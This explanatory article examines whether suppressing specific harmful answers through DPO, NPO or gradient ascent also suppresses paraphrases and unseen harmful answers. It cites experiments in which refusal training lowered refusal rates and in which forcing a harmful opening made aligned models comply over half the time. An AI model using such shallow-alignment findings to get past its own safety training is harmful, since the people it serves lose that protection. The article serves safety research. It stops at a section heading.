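# Does lowering the likelihood of specific harmful answers also suppress paraphrases and unseen harmful answers?

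## What it means to lower the probability of one text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue almost any passage, including many harmful ones. They then use safety training to make it decline harmful requests. One common method takes a prompt and an answer that human or automated raters marked as bad, and trains the model to make that answer less likely. Developers can collect only a small fraction of the bad answers a model could give, so the method depends on its effect spreading to answers outside the examples. The effect did spread in some experiments, but in others the probability moved to different harmful answers.

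### From tokens to whole answers

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of the answer written so far, it computes a vector called the hidden state and multiplies it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each product is that token's score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. The likelihood of a whole answer $y$ is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

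$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before the $k$-th. A product of many numbers below one shrinks quickly, so researchers mostly use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative natural logarithm of a token's probability is called its surprise and is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of 0 nats, and a token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.69 nats.

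All the possible answers to a prompt form a tree. At the root, the model divides a probability of one among the possible first tokens, then divides each token's share among the possible second tokens, and so on. A special end token marks each finished answer. The probabilities of all the finished answers add up to one unless the model has some chance of never stopping. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy model with a two-letter alphabet whose finished texts have a total probability of only a third, because the model can never stop once it has produced one of the letters. The paper also proves that the total is always one for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer's hidden state stays within a bounded region however long the text gets, so the probability of the end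 token stays above a fixed minimum at every step, which ensures that the model eventually stops.

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so when training lowers the probability of one answer, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount. The difficulty is knowing which answers become more likely.

### Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO

A loss is a number that training pushes down by small changes to the model's parameters. The simplest loss for suppressing a text $y^-$ is its own log-likelihood, averaged over the bad examples:

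$$L_{\text{GA}}=\log \pi(y^-\mid x)$$

Gradient ascent lowers a text's probability by raising the loss that ordinary training reduces. It is mainly used in unlearning, the removal of particular content or knowledge from a model. Its objective improves whenever the target's likelihood falls, without limit and however low the likelihood already is, and it contains no other term. A text whose probability is already close to zero therefore continues to change the parameters as strongly as before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed this for a simple linear classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They then observed the same problem on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of 200 invented author biographies. The model's general ability quickly fell to zero and its output became gibberish.

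Direct preference optimization, or DPO, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and trains on pairs. Each prompt has a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$; in safety training the chosen one is often a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. The loss compares the model with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy from before this stage of training:

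$$m=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

DPO rewards a larger $m$, the amount by which the log-likelihood gap between the two responses exceeds the gap under the reference model. It weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and the constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss changes with $m$. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

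DPO does not constrain the level of either likelihood. A margin of 10 can mean that the chosen response rose by 10 nats, or that it fell by 10 while the rejected one fell by 20, and the loss is the same. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that under standard DPO on Pythia-410M, a small open model, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats and that of the rejected responses by 26.35. The loss improved because the gap widened by more than 14 nats, even though a fall of 11.90 nats makes a text roughly 150,000 times less likely. Meanwhile, the output that was already most likely gained 5.85 nats. This is an instance of the squeezing effect, in which probability moves from a suppressed text to answers that were already likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall of the chosen response likelihood displacement. In one of its experiments,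 DPO training meant to teach refusal cut the share of unsafe prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is what Zhang and colleagues got by deleting the chosen response from DPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio inside the inner brackets. The weight starts at 1 and goes to zero as the text becomes much less likely under the trained model than under the reference model, so NPO gradually stops lowering the text's probability. In a logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO and linearly under gradient ascent.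 As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

How soon NPO lets go depends a lot on $\beta$. Take a 200-token answer and make every token about 5% less likely. The whole text drops by 10 nats. With $\beta=1$ the weight is then about 0.00009 and training on that text has in effect ended, although no single word has changed much. With $\beta=0.1$ the weight is still 0.54. (These figures are arithmetic from the formula, not experimental results.)

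None of the three losses has a term for a paraphrase, for another answer to the same prompt, or for any other prompt. Developers often add other terms, such as a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, and a retain loss, which raises the likelihood of harmless examples, called the retain data, so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's general ability, but raising it further made forgetting worse. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts.

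### Paraphrases, other answers, other prompts

Asking whether the suppression generalizes can mean at least three things. Suppose a prompt asks for help with a crime, and the rejected response in the training data describes one method.

A paraphrase describes the same method in different words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that an unlearned model should give low likelihood to both the target answers and their rephrasings. A description of a different method is an unseen response to a seen prompt. It shares little content with the rejected text but would do as much damage. The third case is prompts about other crimes, which appear nowhere in the training data. For this case, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an expression for how one training step on one prompt changes the model's predictions on another, but only for the first token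 of the answer, because whole sequences are too complicated. The paper is about over-refusal, where a model starts declining harmless requests, so suppression that spreads to new prompts is not always desirable.

Success on one of these does not imply success on the others. If a model learns to begin its reply to this prompt with a refusal, it suppresses every paraphrase and every alternative method for that prompt, but its replies to other prompts may not change. A model that has lost one fact cannot state it in any wording, though it may still be able to give a second method that works as well.

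DPO trains on a chosen response, here a refusal, as well as a rejected one. Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, raising the refusal's probability lowers the total for everything else. If harmful answers become rarer after DPO, the cause may be the increase in the refusal's probability rather than the decrease in the rejected text's. Gradient ascent and NPO on their own have no chosen response, so they isolate suppression better, but they are further from how developers usually do safety training.

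### How little one text weighs

If a harmful answer runs to 200 tokens with an average surprise of 0.5 nats per token, its log-likelihood is −100 and its probability is $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$. These numbers are assumed, but the probability stays tiny over a wide range of values. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor of several models, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A surprise of 0.5 nats corresponds to a branching factor of about 1.65. For the opening of an answer, they report values as different as 12 in a base model (one without instruction or safety training) and 1.2 in an aligned model (one with it). Even at 1.2 for all 200 tokens, a typical answer would have a probability of only about 1 in $7\times10^{15}$. A very short answer is an exception, because a single word can hold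 most of the probability.

Removing that one 200-token text therefore frees almost no probability. If the model answered the prompt harmfully half the time before, removing even ten thousand such texts would not measurably change that rate. Safety improves only if the update also changes the probabilities of texts that were not in the training data. It nearly always changes some of them, because the probability of every text depends on the same parameters.

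The effect on other harmful answers depends on which tokens of the rejected text become less likely. Suppose the model opens its reply to the harmful prompt with a compliant word 30% of the time and with a refusal otherwise, and training makes the rejected text ten times less likely, a drop of 2.3 nats. If the whole drop falls on the opening word, that word goes from 30% to 3%, and every answer that begins with it becomes ten times rarer, including paraphrases and answers that describe other methods. If the whole drop falls on the 150th token, it directly affects only answers that share the first 149, and the model can still use a close synonym in that position. All three losses have the same value in both cases because they depend only on the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. Even a drop on the opening word makes the model safer only if the freed probability goes to a refusal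 rather than to another compliant opening.

Real models do seem to split between refusing and answering in the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. The aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base Gemma-7B, the same change reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how to continue a refusal, but not to start one reliably.

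Qi and colleagues also compared aligned and base models token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The difference was much larger in the first few tokens than later. They think this is because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer during training, so it receives almost no penalty there. When they forced aligned models to continue from the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

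Work from 2026 mostly agrees that safety training acts mainly on a response's opening words. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes the safety of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as concentrated in the very first output tokens. When its method for finding safety-relevant tokens looked only one token deep, it picked out words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats the pattern as common knowledge about current models. Its own system writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision, and the effect of training peaks around the decision token, so the branching point comes later but still exists. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering and reports a divergence from the base model that stays high through the reasoning and the final answer. This looks like an exception, but a large divergence only shows that the text changed, and a new style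 of reasoning would also produce one. All these results concern complete safety-training methods, so they show where safety is concentrated, not how much of it came from lowering the probability of rejected texts.

### Refusal rate, attack success rate, perplexity

Most experiments on this subject report one or more of three measures. One is the refusal rate, the share of unsafe prompts that a model declines, as scored by a judge model (another language model that reads the replies). This measure can fail to distinguish harmful answers from useless ones, because a model that produces gibberish may not count as refusing either.

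The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised or otherwise manipulated, that get an answer judged harmful. Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, use this term only for runs under attack and call the same share without an attack the harmfulness rate. The attack success rate covers only the attacks that the researchers tried.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so the 200-token answer above has a perplexity of about 1.65. A higher value means a less likely text. Perplexity describes only the text being scored, so it can miss a rewording. In one case from Li and colleagues, a target answer's score on a related probability measure fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the same fact in a shorter sentence. Averaging also hides changes at the branching points. Cutting the opening word's probability from 30% to 3% makes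 every answer that starts with it ten times rarer, but raises the perplexity of the 200-token answer only from 1.65 to 1.67.

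## Where the probability goes when the answer is a single word

When an answer is suppressed, perplexity and other averages don't show which other answers become more likely. If the answer is a single word, the model's whole distribution is one probability per vocabulary token, so researchers can look up which tokens became more likely. Razin and colleagues used one-word answers in their simplest experiment.

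### One prompt, two words, a hundred steps

They used the Persona dataset's 1,000 prompts about one trait, the belief that the ends justify the means. Each prompt shows the model a statement and asks whether it would say such a thing. Only some of the statements fit the trait.

The models first received brief supervised fine-tuning on all 1,000 prompts. If a statement fitted the trait, the label was "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", picked at random. If it did not, the label was "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" or "Absolutely". This imitates safety training on a small scale, since the model learns to reject the bad statements.

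Razin and colleagues then picked one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. Pairs such as "No" over "Never" were always used with statements that fit the trait, so "Yes" is the unsafe answer on those prompts. They did this ten times per word pair, with different prompts, on the open models OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable optimization cannot explain their results. This left five to ten runs per pair.

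They call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as preferable as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those responses are substantially less preferable, for example because they mean the opposite. In the table below, a word marked "(sp.)" also stands for its other spellings, such as "no" in lower case or with a space in front, which are different tokens from "No".

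| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen word | Chosen word, start to step 100 | Other words that gained, same meaning | Other words that gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | "yes" (sp.) | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | among the top three gainers in 1 of 8 runs | "No" with a space | "Yes" (sp.) |
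| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | "yes" (sp.) | none |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | "no" (sp.) | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | never among the top three gainers | "yes" (sp.) | none |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | "sure" (sp.) | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Each drop is the largest between any two training steps, averaged over runs, so it can start partway through training and overstate the overall loss. In four of the six rows, the chosen word's probability ended higher than it began, and in three of those it ended much higher. The probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell by 0.59 at some point but still ended 0.86 above where it started. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing a model before and after training, so those four pairs show displacement only if the comparison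 starts partway through training.

When the preferred and rejected words were opposites, the probability stayed on words with the preferred meaning. The clearest case is Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Yes" over "No". The probability of the token "Yes" fell almost to zero, but by step 100 three other spellings of "Yes" had gained about 0.97 in total. That left at most about 3% for everything else, including every spelling of "No". Here, suppressing the token "No" also suppressed its variants, although other spellings of the preferred word were available to take up the probability.

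### A reversal that came and went

The words of a different meaning appear only where the two trained words were close in meaning. Razin and colleagues trace this to the vectors the model stores for its tokens. Their appendix lists the tokens that had gained the most probability since the start of training at steps 5, 25 and 100, and these lists complicate the findings above.

In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average by step 5, and "Yes" was among the top three gainers in all eight runs. Other spellings of "Yes" also gained in about half the runs. Weighting each gain by the number of runs in which it appeared, forms of "Yes" had taken up about 0.66 of the total probability, as calculated from the appendix figures. The preferred answer, "No", was a top gainer in only four runs. So a few steps of training meant to strengthen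 a refusal left the model agreeing to make the unsafe statement about two times in three or more.

By step 25, no form of "Yes" was left among the tokens that had gained the most probability. In all eight runs, the lower-case "no" with a space had gained 0.90 and its capitalized form 0.09. At step 100, variants of "No" still had the gains. The exact token "No" had lost nearly all its probability, but a person reading the output would have seen the answer the training was meant to produce.

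The reversals in the other two models were much weaker. In Gemma-2B, "Yeah" gained 0.13 in one run out of ten by step 5, and "yes" gained less than 0.01 in two. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Never" and "No" were each among the top three gainers in one run out of five, with gains between 0.11 and 0.34, while "Sure" was a top gainer in four of the five, with an average gain of 0.79. Both models had settled on the chosen word by step 25. Similar pairs can push probability towards the opposite meaning in all three models, but this was the typical outcome under DPO only in OLMo-1B.

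Whether a developer should worry about a temporary reversal depends on when training stops. The loss does not reveal the reversal, because it tracks only the gap between "No" and "Never", and it fell at every step of every reported run, even while "Yes" was rising. Ordinary preference training also stays close to the early part of such a run, because it usually goes through the data once or a few times and so gives each pair few updates of its own. In the same paper's tests on full-length answers, Razin and colleagues made one pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32, or 16 steps, at the same learning rate. Step counts in the two settings are not equivalent, since each of these 16 steps used different pairs and updates from one pair can help or hurt another. Still, there is no reason to assume that a normal run gets past the stage at which OLMo-1B was giving the wrong answer.

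Training for longer does not reliably fix this either. Razin and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B that had not gone through the fine-tuning round to prefer "Sure" over "Yes". The probability of "Sure" had risen by 0.88 by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on "certain", which was not in the training pair. By step 100 it was back on "Sure". In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the probability of responses from a small probing dataset in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The probability of the chosen responses rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of the rejected ones fell throughout. The only sure way to check is to look at the model's answers at several points in training.

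### Without fine-tuning, and with another loss

Earlier work had attributed the loss of probability on chosen responses to the initial fine-tuning round. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on base models without that round. The chosen word's probability still fell at some point for every pair, by between 0.10 and 0.99, so fine-tuning is not the cause. Fine-tuning did affect where the probability went. Without it, the reversal disappeared in OLMo-1B, where "No" gained 0.98 by step 5, and became much stronger in Gemma-2B, where "Yes" gained 0.40 in seven of ten runs. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Something", which is neither the chosen word nor its opposite, also rose by 0.33 in four of nine runs.

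They also tried IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write its loss in a form that amounts to

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $m$ is the same margin that DPO uses. The loss is lowest when the margin hits a fixed target, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. With this loss, words of a different meaning gained in all three similar pairs. In Llama-3-8B they were "Maybe", "Perhaps" and, in one run out of seven, "Never", with gains of 0.03 or less. The table shows how the largest gain by any form of "yes" developed in the other two models when the pair was "No" over "Never".

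| Model and training | By step 5 | By step 25 | By step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, DPO after fine-tuning | "Yes" +0.40 (8 of 8 runs) | none | none |
| OLMo-1B, DPO on the base model | none | none | none |
| OLMo-1B, IPO after fine-tuning | "Yes" +0.05 (9 of 10) | "Yes" +0.50 (10 of 10) | practically zero |
| Gemma-2B, DPO after fine-tuning | "Yeah" +0.13 (1 of 10) | none | none |
| Gemma-2B, DPO on the base model | "Yes" +0.40 (7 of 10) | none | none |
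| Gemma-2B, IPO after fine-tuning | "Yeah" +0.03 (8 of 10) | "Yeah" +0.45 (6 of 10) | none |

"None" means that no form of "yes" was among the top three gainers in any run.

The reversal came later with IPO, but Razin and colleagues had also cut the learning rate to a tenth because IPO was unstable at the higher one. Multiplying steps by learning rate roughly measures how far the parameters have moved. By that measure, the IPO reversal at step 25 is at $2.5\times10^{-7}$ and the DPO reversal at step 5 is at $5\times10^{-7}$. IPO at step 100 ($10^{-6}$) and DPO at step 25 ($2.5\times10^{-6}$) are both past the reversal. So the two losses may well take OLMo-1B along much the same path at different speeds, although three checkpoints per run are weak evidence for that.

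The reversal can be large, but in this experiment the model had returned to some form of "No" by step 100 in every configuration with "No" over "Never".

There appears to be no direct replication of Razin and colleagues' result on newer models. The nearest independent test is by Yuan and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, to label tweets by sentiment. For each tweet, either "Positive" or "Negative" was the chosen word and the other was the rejected one. Training raised the probability of the chosen word and lowered that of the rejected one. This does not contradict Razin and colleagues, because the two labels are opposites, and their own opposite pairs also kept the probability on the intended meaning. Yuan and colleagues did not train two near-synonyms against each other.

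### What one word leaves out

Yuan and colleagues then lengthened the answers by adding the same words after both labels, first as "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", then with a longer ending that finished "based on my judgement". The likelihood of the chosen answer now fell, and it fell further with the longer ending. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that the shared words cause this. The chosen word still becomes more likely at the position where the answers differ, but the identical words after it become less likely, because the loss raises their probability in one answer and lowers it in a nearly identical context in the other. The likelihood of the whole chosen answer can therefore fall even as the model picks the right label more often than before. One-word experiments cannot show this, because the likelihood of the answer is then the same as the likelihood of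 picking the label.

The amounts of probability also differ. In OLMo-1B, "No" had a probability of 0.85 before it fell, so its loss had to visibly raise the probability of other answers. A single long answer has too little probability for its loss to have a visible effect.

It is also much harder to tell which long responses gain probability. Jian and colleagues object that the theory behind the one-word result assumes single-token outputs. This objection is only partly fair, because Razin and colleagues extend their analysis of the chosen response to answers of any length. But they concede that it is generally difficult to describe which kinds of long responses gain probability, or to sort them into benign and catastrophic.

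Two tests used longer answers. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to a single multiplication question and trained on five correct ones against five wrong ones. The answer that was most likely before training gained probability, although it was in neither group. In a test on a single training pair, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update raised the probability of the chosen answer and of hand-made rewordings of it, but barely changed the probability of unrelated answers. This resembles the gains for spelling variants in the one-word runs, but it is little evidence about rewordings of the rejected answer, because the rewordings tested were of the chosen one.

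The one-word test is probably most informative about the opening of a reply, where a model commits to refusing or complying. If the chosen and rejected responses both open with a refusal, in slightly different words, their first tokens are a pair much like "No" and "Never". If the probability of a compliant opening rose briefly at that position, every answer that begins with it would also become more likely. Whether this happens in a real reply also depends on the hundreds of tokens that follow, because training on each of them changes the same parameters.

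## Why training on two texts changes the probability of all the others

Because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between two likelihoods, two models can have the same loss and behave in opposite ways. Suppose a model can reply to a harmful prompt in four ways. It can give the chosen refusal from the training pair, the rejected harmful answer from the same pair, some other refusal, or a harmful answer that appears nowhere in the data. Here are two models that training might produce, with invented probabilities:

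| | Chosen refusal | Rejected harmful answer | Other refusals | Unseen harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In both models the chosen refusal is four times as likely as the rejected answer, so if both started from the same reference model, they have the same DPO loss. But Model A refuses 85% of the time, while Model B gives a harmful answer 91% of the time, even though it gives the rejected answer a tenth as often as Model A does. Which model a developer gets therefore depends on how each update changes the probabilities of texts that the loss leaves out.

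### Two accounts from 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) formalized this gap in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which compares DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. In their PPO pipeline, developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Xu and colleagues proved that any model PPO can produce from a set of pairs also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot produce some of the models that minimize the DPO loss.

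Xu and colleagues' counterexample has three possible answers. The reference model splits its probability between the first two and never gives the third, and the only training pair labels the first as better than the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for the first two answers, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum when $b=0$. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO's penalty rules that model out because the reference model never gives the third answer. The zeros are artificial, since a softmax never outputs an exact zero, but they also trained a small network with eight prompts and eight answers. After DPO, the probability of one answer outside the training pairs had risen from 0.11 to 0.23.

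Their tests on language models gave mixed results. They trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs with safety labels. DPO raised the share of safe replies from 41.6% to 55.4%, compared with 99.5% for PPO. DPO reached 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers, and 95.8% when they also removed the pairs in which both answers had the same safety label. DPO therefore made the model safer in every version of this test, a result the theorem neither implies nor rules out. DPO did much worse on programming. A fine-tuned Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the CodeContest test problems, but the DPO model solved none after one pass through the data and often wrote meaningless code.

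Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, objected that this analysis covers only the endpoint of training, not how a model gets there. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's likelihood, $\pi^-$, divided by its slope with respect to the chosen response's likelihood, $\pi^+$, is $-\pi^+/\pi^-$. As the rejected response becomes rare, its slope grows without limit (for $\beta<1$) while the slope for the chosen response shrinks to zero. They concluded that DPO gradually comes to do little except lower the rejected response's likelihood, that the chosen response's likelihood then falls too because the two responses often share many tokens, and that the lost probability disperses randomly over unseen responses.

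They also simulated this with a small network that had four prompts and ten responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the training pairs. Each of the eight trained responses started with a probability of 0.12, which left about 0.02 for each unseen one. The chosen responses gained probability at first. Later they lost probability, and the two unseen responses gained it.

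The simulation is informative, but the derivation has a problem. Yan and colleagues measure slopes against the probabilities themselves, whereas a model's parameters act on scores, and a small change in a score multiplies a tiny probability by a factor close to one. Measured against log-likelihoods, the slope for the rejected response is $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which never exceeds $\beta$, and the slope for the chosen response is its negative. The infinite slope therefore comes from measuring against probabilities. A weaker version of the claim may still hold, because the two responses can differ in how strongly they change the parameters. The claim that the probability disperses randomly holds up less well, as the next step shows.

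### The coupling rule

Write $g_z$ for the gradient of $\log\pi(z\mid x)$, the list of numbers that says how much the log-likelihood of a text $z$ would rise if each parameter rose slightly. One step of DPO with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_{+}-g_{-})$$

where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. For a small step, the change in any log-likelihood is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters:

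$$\Delta\log\pi(z\mid x')\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\langle g_z,\;g_{+}-g_{-}\rangle$$

An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the parameter changes that make one text more likely also tend to make the other more likely. The text $z$ can be a paraphrase, an unrelated answer or an answer to a different prompt $x'$. For gradient ascent, the factor in front is $\eta$ and the $g_+$ term drops out, so any text whose gradient has a positive inner product with $g_-$ becomes less likely. The same is true for NPO, which replaces $\eta$ with its own weight.

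Under this rule, DPO can suppress a paraphrase of the rejected answer while making another text more likely. If the paraphrase has an inner product of 3 with $g_-$ and 1 with $g_+$, its change is proportional to 1 − 3 = −2, so its probability falls. If another text has an inner product of −1 with $g_-$ and 0 with $g_+$, its change is proportional to 0 − (−1) = +1. That text gains probability because its inner product with $g_-$ is negative, even though it doesn't resemble the chosen response.

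The probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one, so the average of $\Delta\log\pi(z\mid x)$ over those answers, weighted by their probabilities, is zero to first order. Many rare answers can therefore all become less likely while one common answer becomes slightly more likely.

Yuan and colleagues derived how the likelihoods of the two training texts themselves change. The chosen response's likelihood changes in proportion to $\|g_+\|^2-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$ and the rejected one's in proportion to $\langle g_+,g_-\rangle-\|g_-\|^2$. If the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. If it lies between them, both likelihoods fall when the rejected gradient is longer and rise when the chosen gradient is longer. A model can therefore become more likely to give the rejected answer even as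 its loss improves. With DPO on a summarization dataset, Yuan and colleagues mostly saw both likelihoods fall. The rejected gradient was often longer, which is the part of Yan and colleagues' claim that still holds.

Two texts can be alike under this rule even if they differ in meaning, because the gradient of an answer is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so shared words count. In Yuan and colleagues' sentiment task, the gradients at the words both answers shared pointed in very similar, sometimes almost identical, directions, while the gradients at "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions. By the same logic, the probability of a harmless text in the same style as a rejected answer might fall further than that of a harmful paraphrase in quite different words.

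Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, wrote the influence of one update on another prediction as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is how the loss pushes the scores on the trained prompt $x_u$, $\mathcal{K}$ is how much this push carries over to the scores on another prompt $x_o$, and $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts for the softmax. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses the same expression to describe how refusals spread between prompts. Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated this kind of spread on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it to label an image as a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for similar-looking images of other digits, and over the whole run the classes 4 and 9 reinforced each other. Their analysis assumes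 that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

### One-word answers

The coupling rule holds for any model, but nobody can determine the inner products by inspection when there are billions of parameters. Razin and colleagues simplified the model to make them explicit. In a real model, the layers compute the hidden state from the text so far. The simplified model instead treats the hidden state for each distinct text so far as a separate set of freely trainable numbers, alongside the token vectors. They also assume infinitely small training steps, so the theorems describe the rate of change at one moment of training.

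Let $W_z$ be the vector of token $z$, with $W_+$ and $W_-$ for the chosen and rejected words. Theorem 1 covers a single prompt with one-word answers. It says that $\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$ changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_+,W_-\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_+-W_-\rangle$$

The first term is large when the chosen and rejected words have similar vectors. The second is large when words that are already likely point in the direction $W_+-W_-$ and so compete with the chosen word. Theorem 2 says which of the other words gain:

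$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\langle W_z,\,W_+-W_-\rangle+c$$

where $c$ is the same for every such word. A word gains most if its vector lines up with the difference between the two trained words, which is not the same as lining up with the chosen word. When the two trained vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction can have little to do with the chosen word's meaning. Razin and colleagues found that much of the difference vector was often at right angles to the chosen word's vector in their models.

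Take a vocabulary of three words with invented two-dimensional vectors: "No" is $(1,0)$, "Never" is $(1.2,-1)$ and "Yes" is $(-1,0.5)$. The model starts with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and DPO trains it to prefer "No" over "Never" by changing only the hidden state. The difference vector is $(1,0)-(1.2,-1)=(-0.2,1)$. The average token vector, weighted by the probabilities, is $(0.81,0)$. To get the initial slope of each word's log-probability, subtract the average from the word's vector and take the inner product with the difference vector:

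- "No": $(0.19,0)\cdot(-0.2,1)\approx-0.04$
- "Never": $(0.39,-1)\cdot(-0.2,1)\approx-1.08$
- "Yes": $(-1.81,0.5)\cdot(-0.2,1)\approx+0.86$

Lowering the loss widens the gap between "No" and "Never", but it also makes "No" slightly less likely and "Yes" more likely. The three slopes, each multiplied by its answer's probability, add up to zero.

Since the token vectors stay the same in this example, the hidden state keeps moving in the same direction. Once it has moved by three times the difference vector, "No" has a probability of 36%, "Never" of 0.1% and "Yes" of 64%. "No" is about 385 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss is very low. The reversal never ends in the example, but in the previous section's OLMo-1B runs, "Yes" had dropped back by step 25. The example must be missing something that matters in real training, and an obvious candidate is change in the token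 vectors.

### If only the token vectors change

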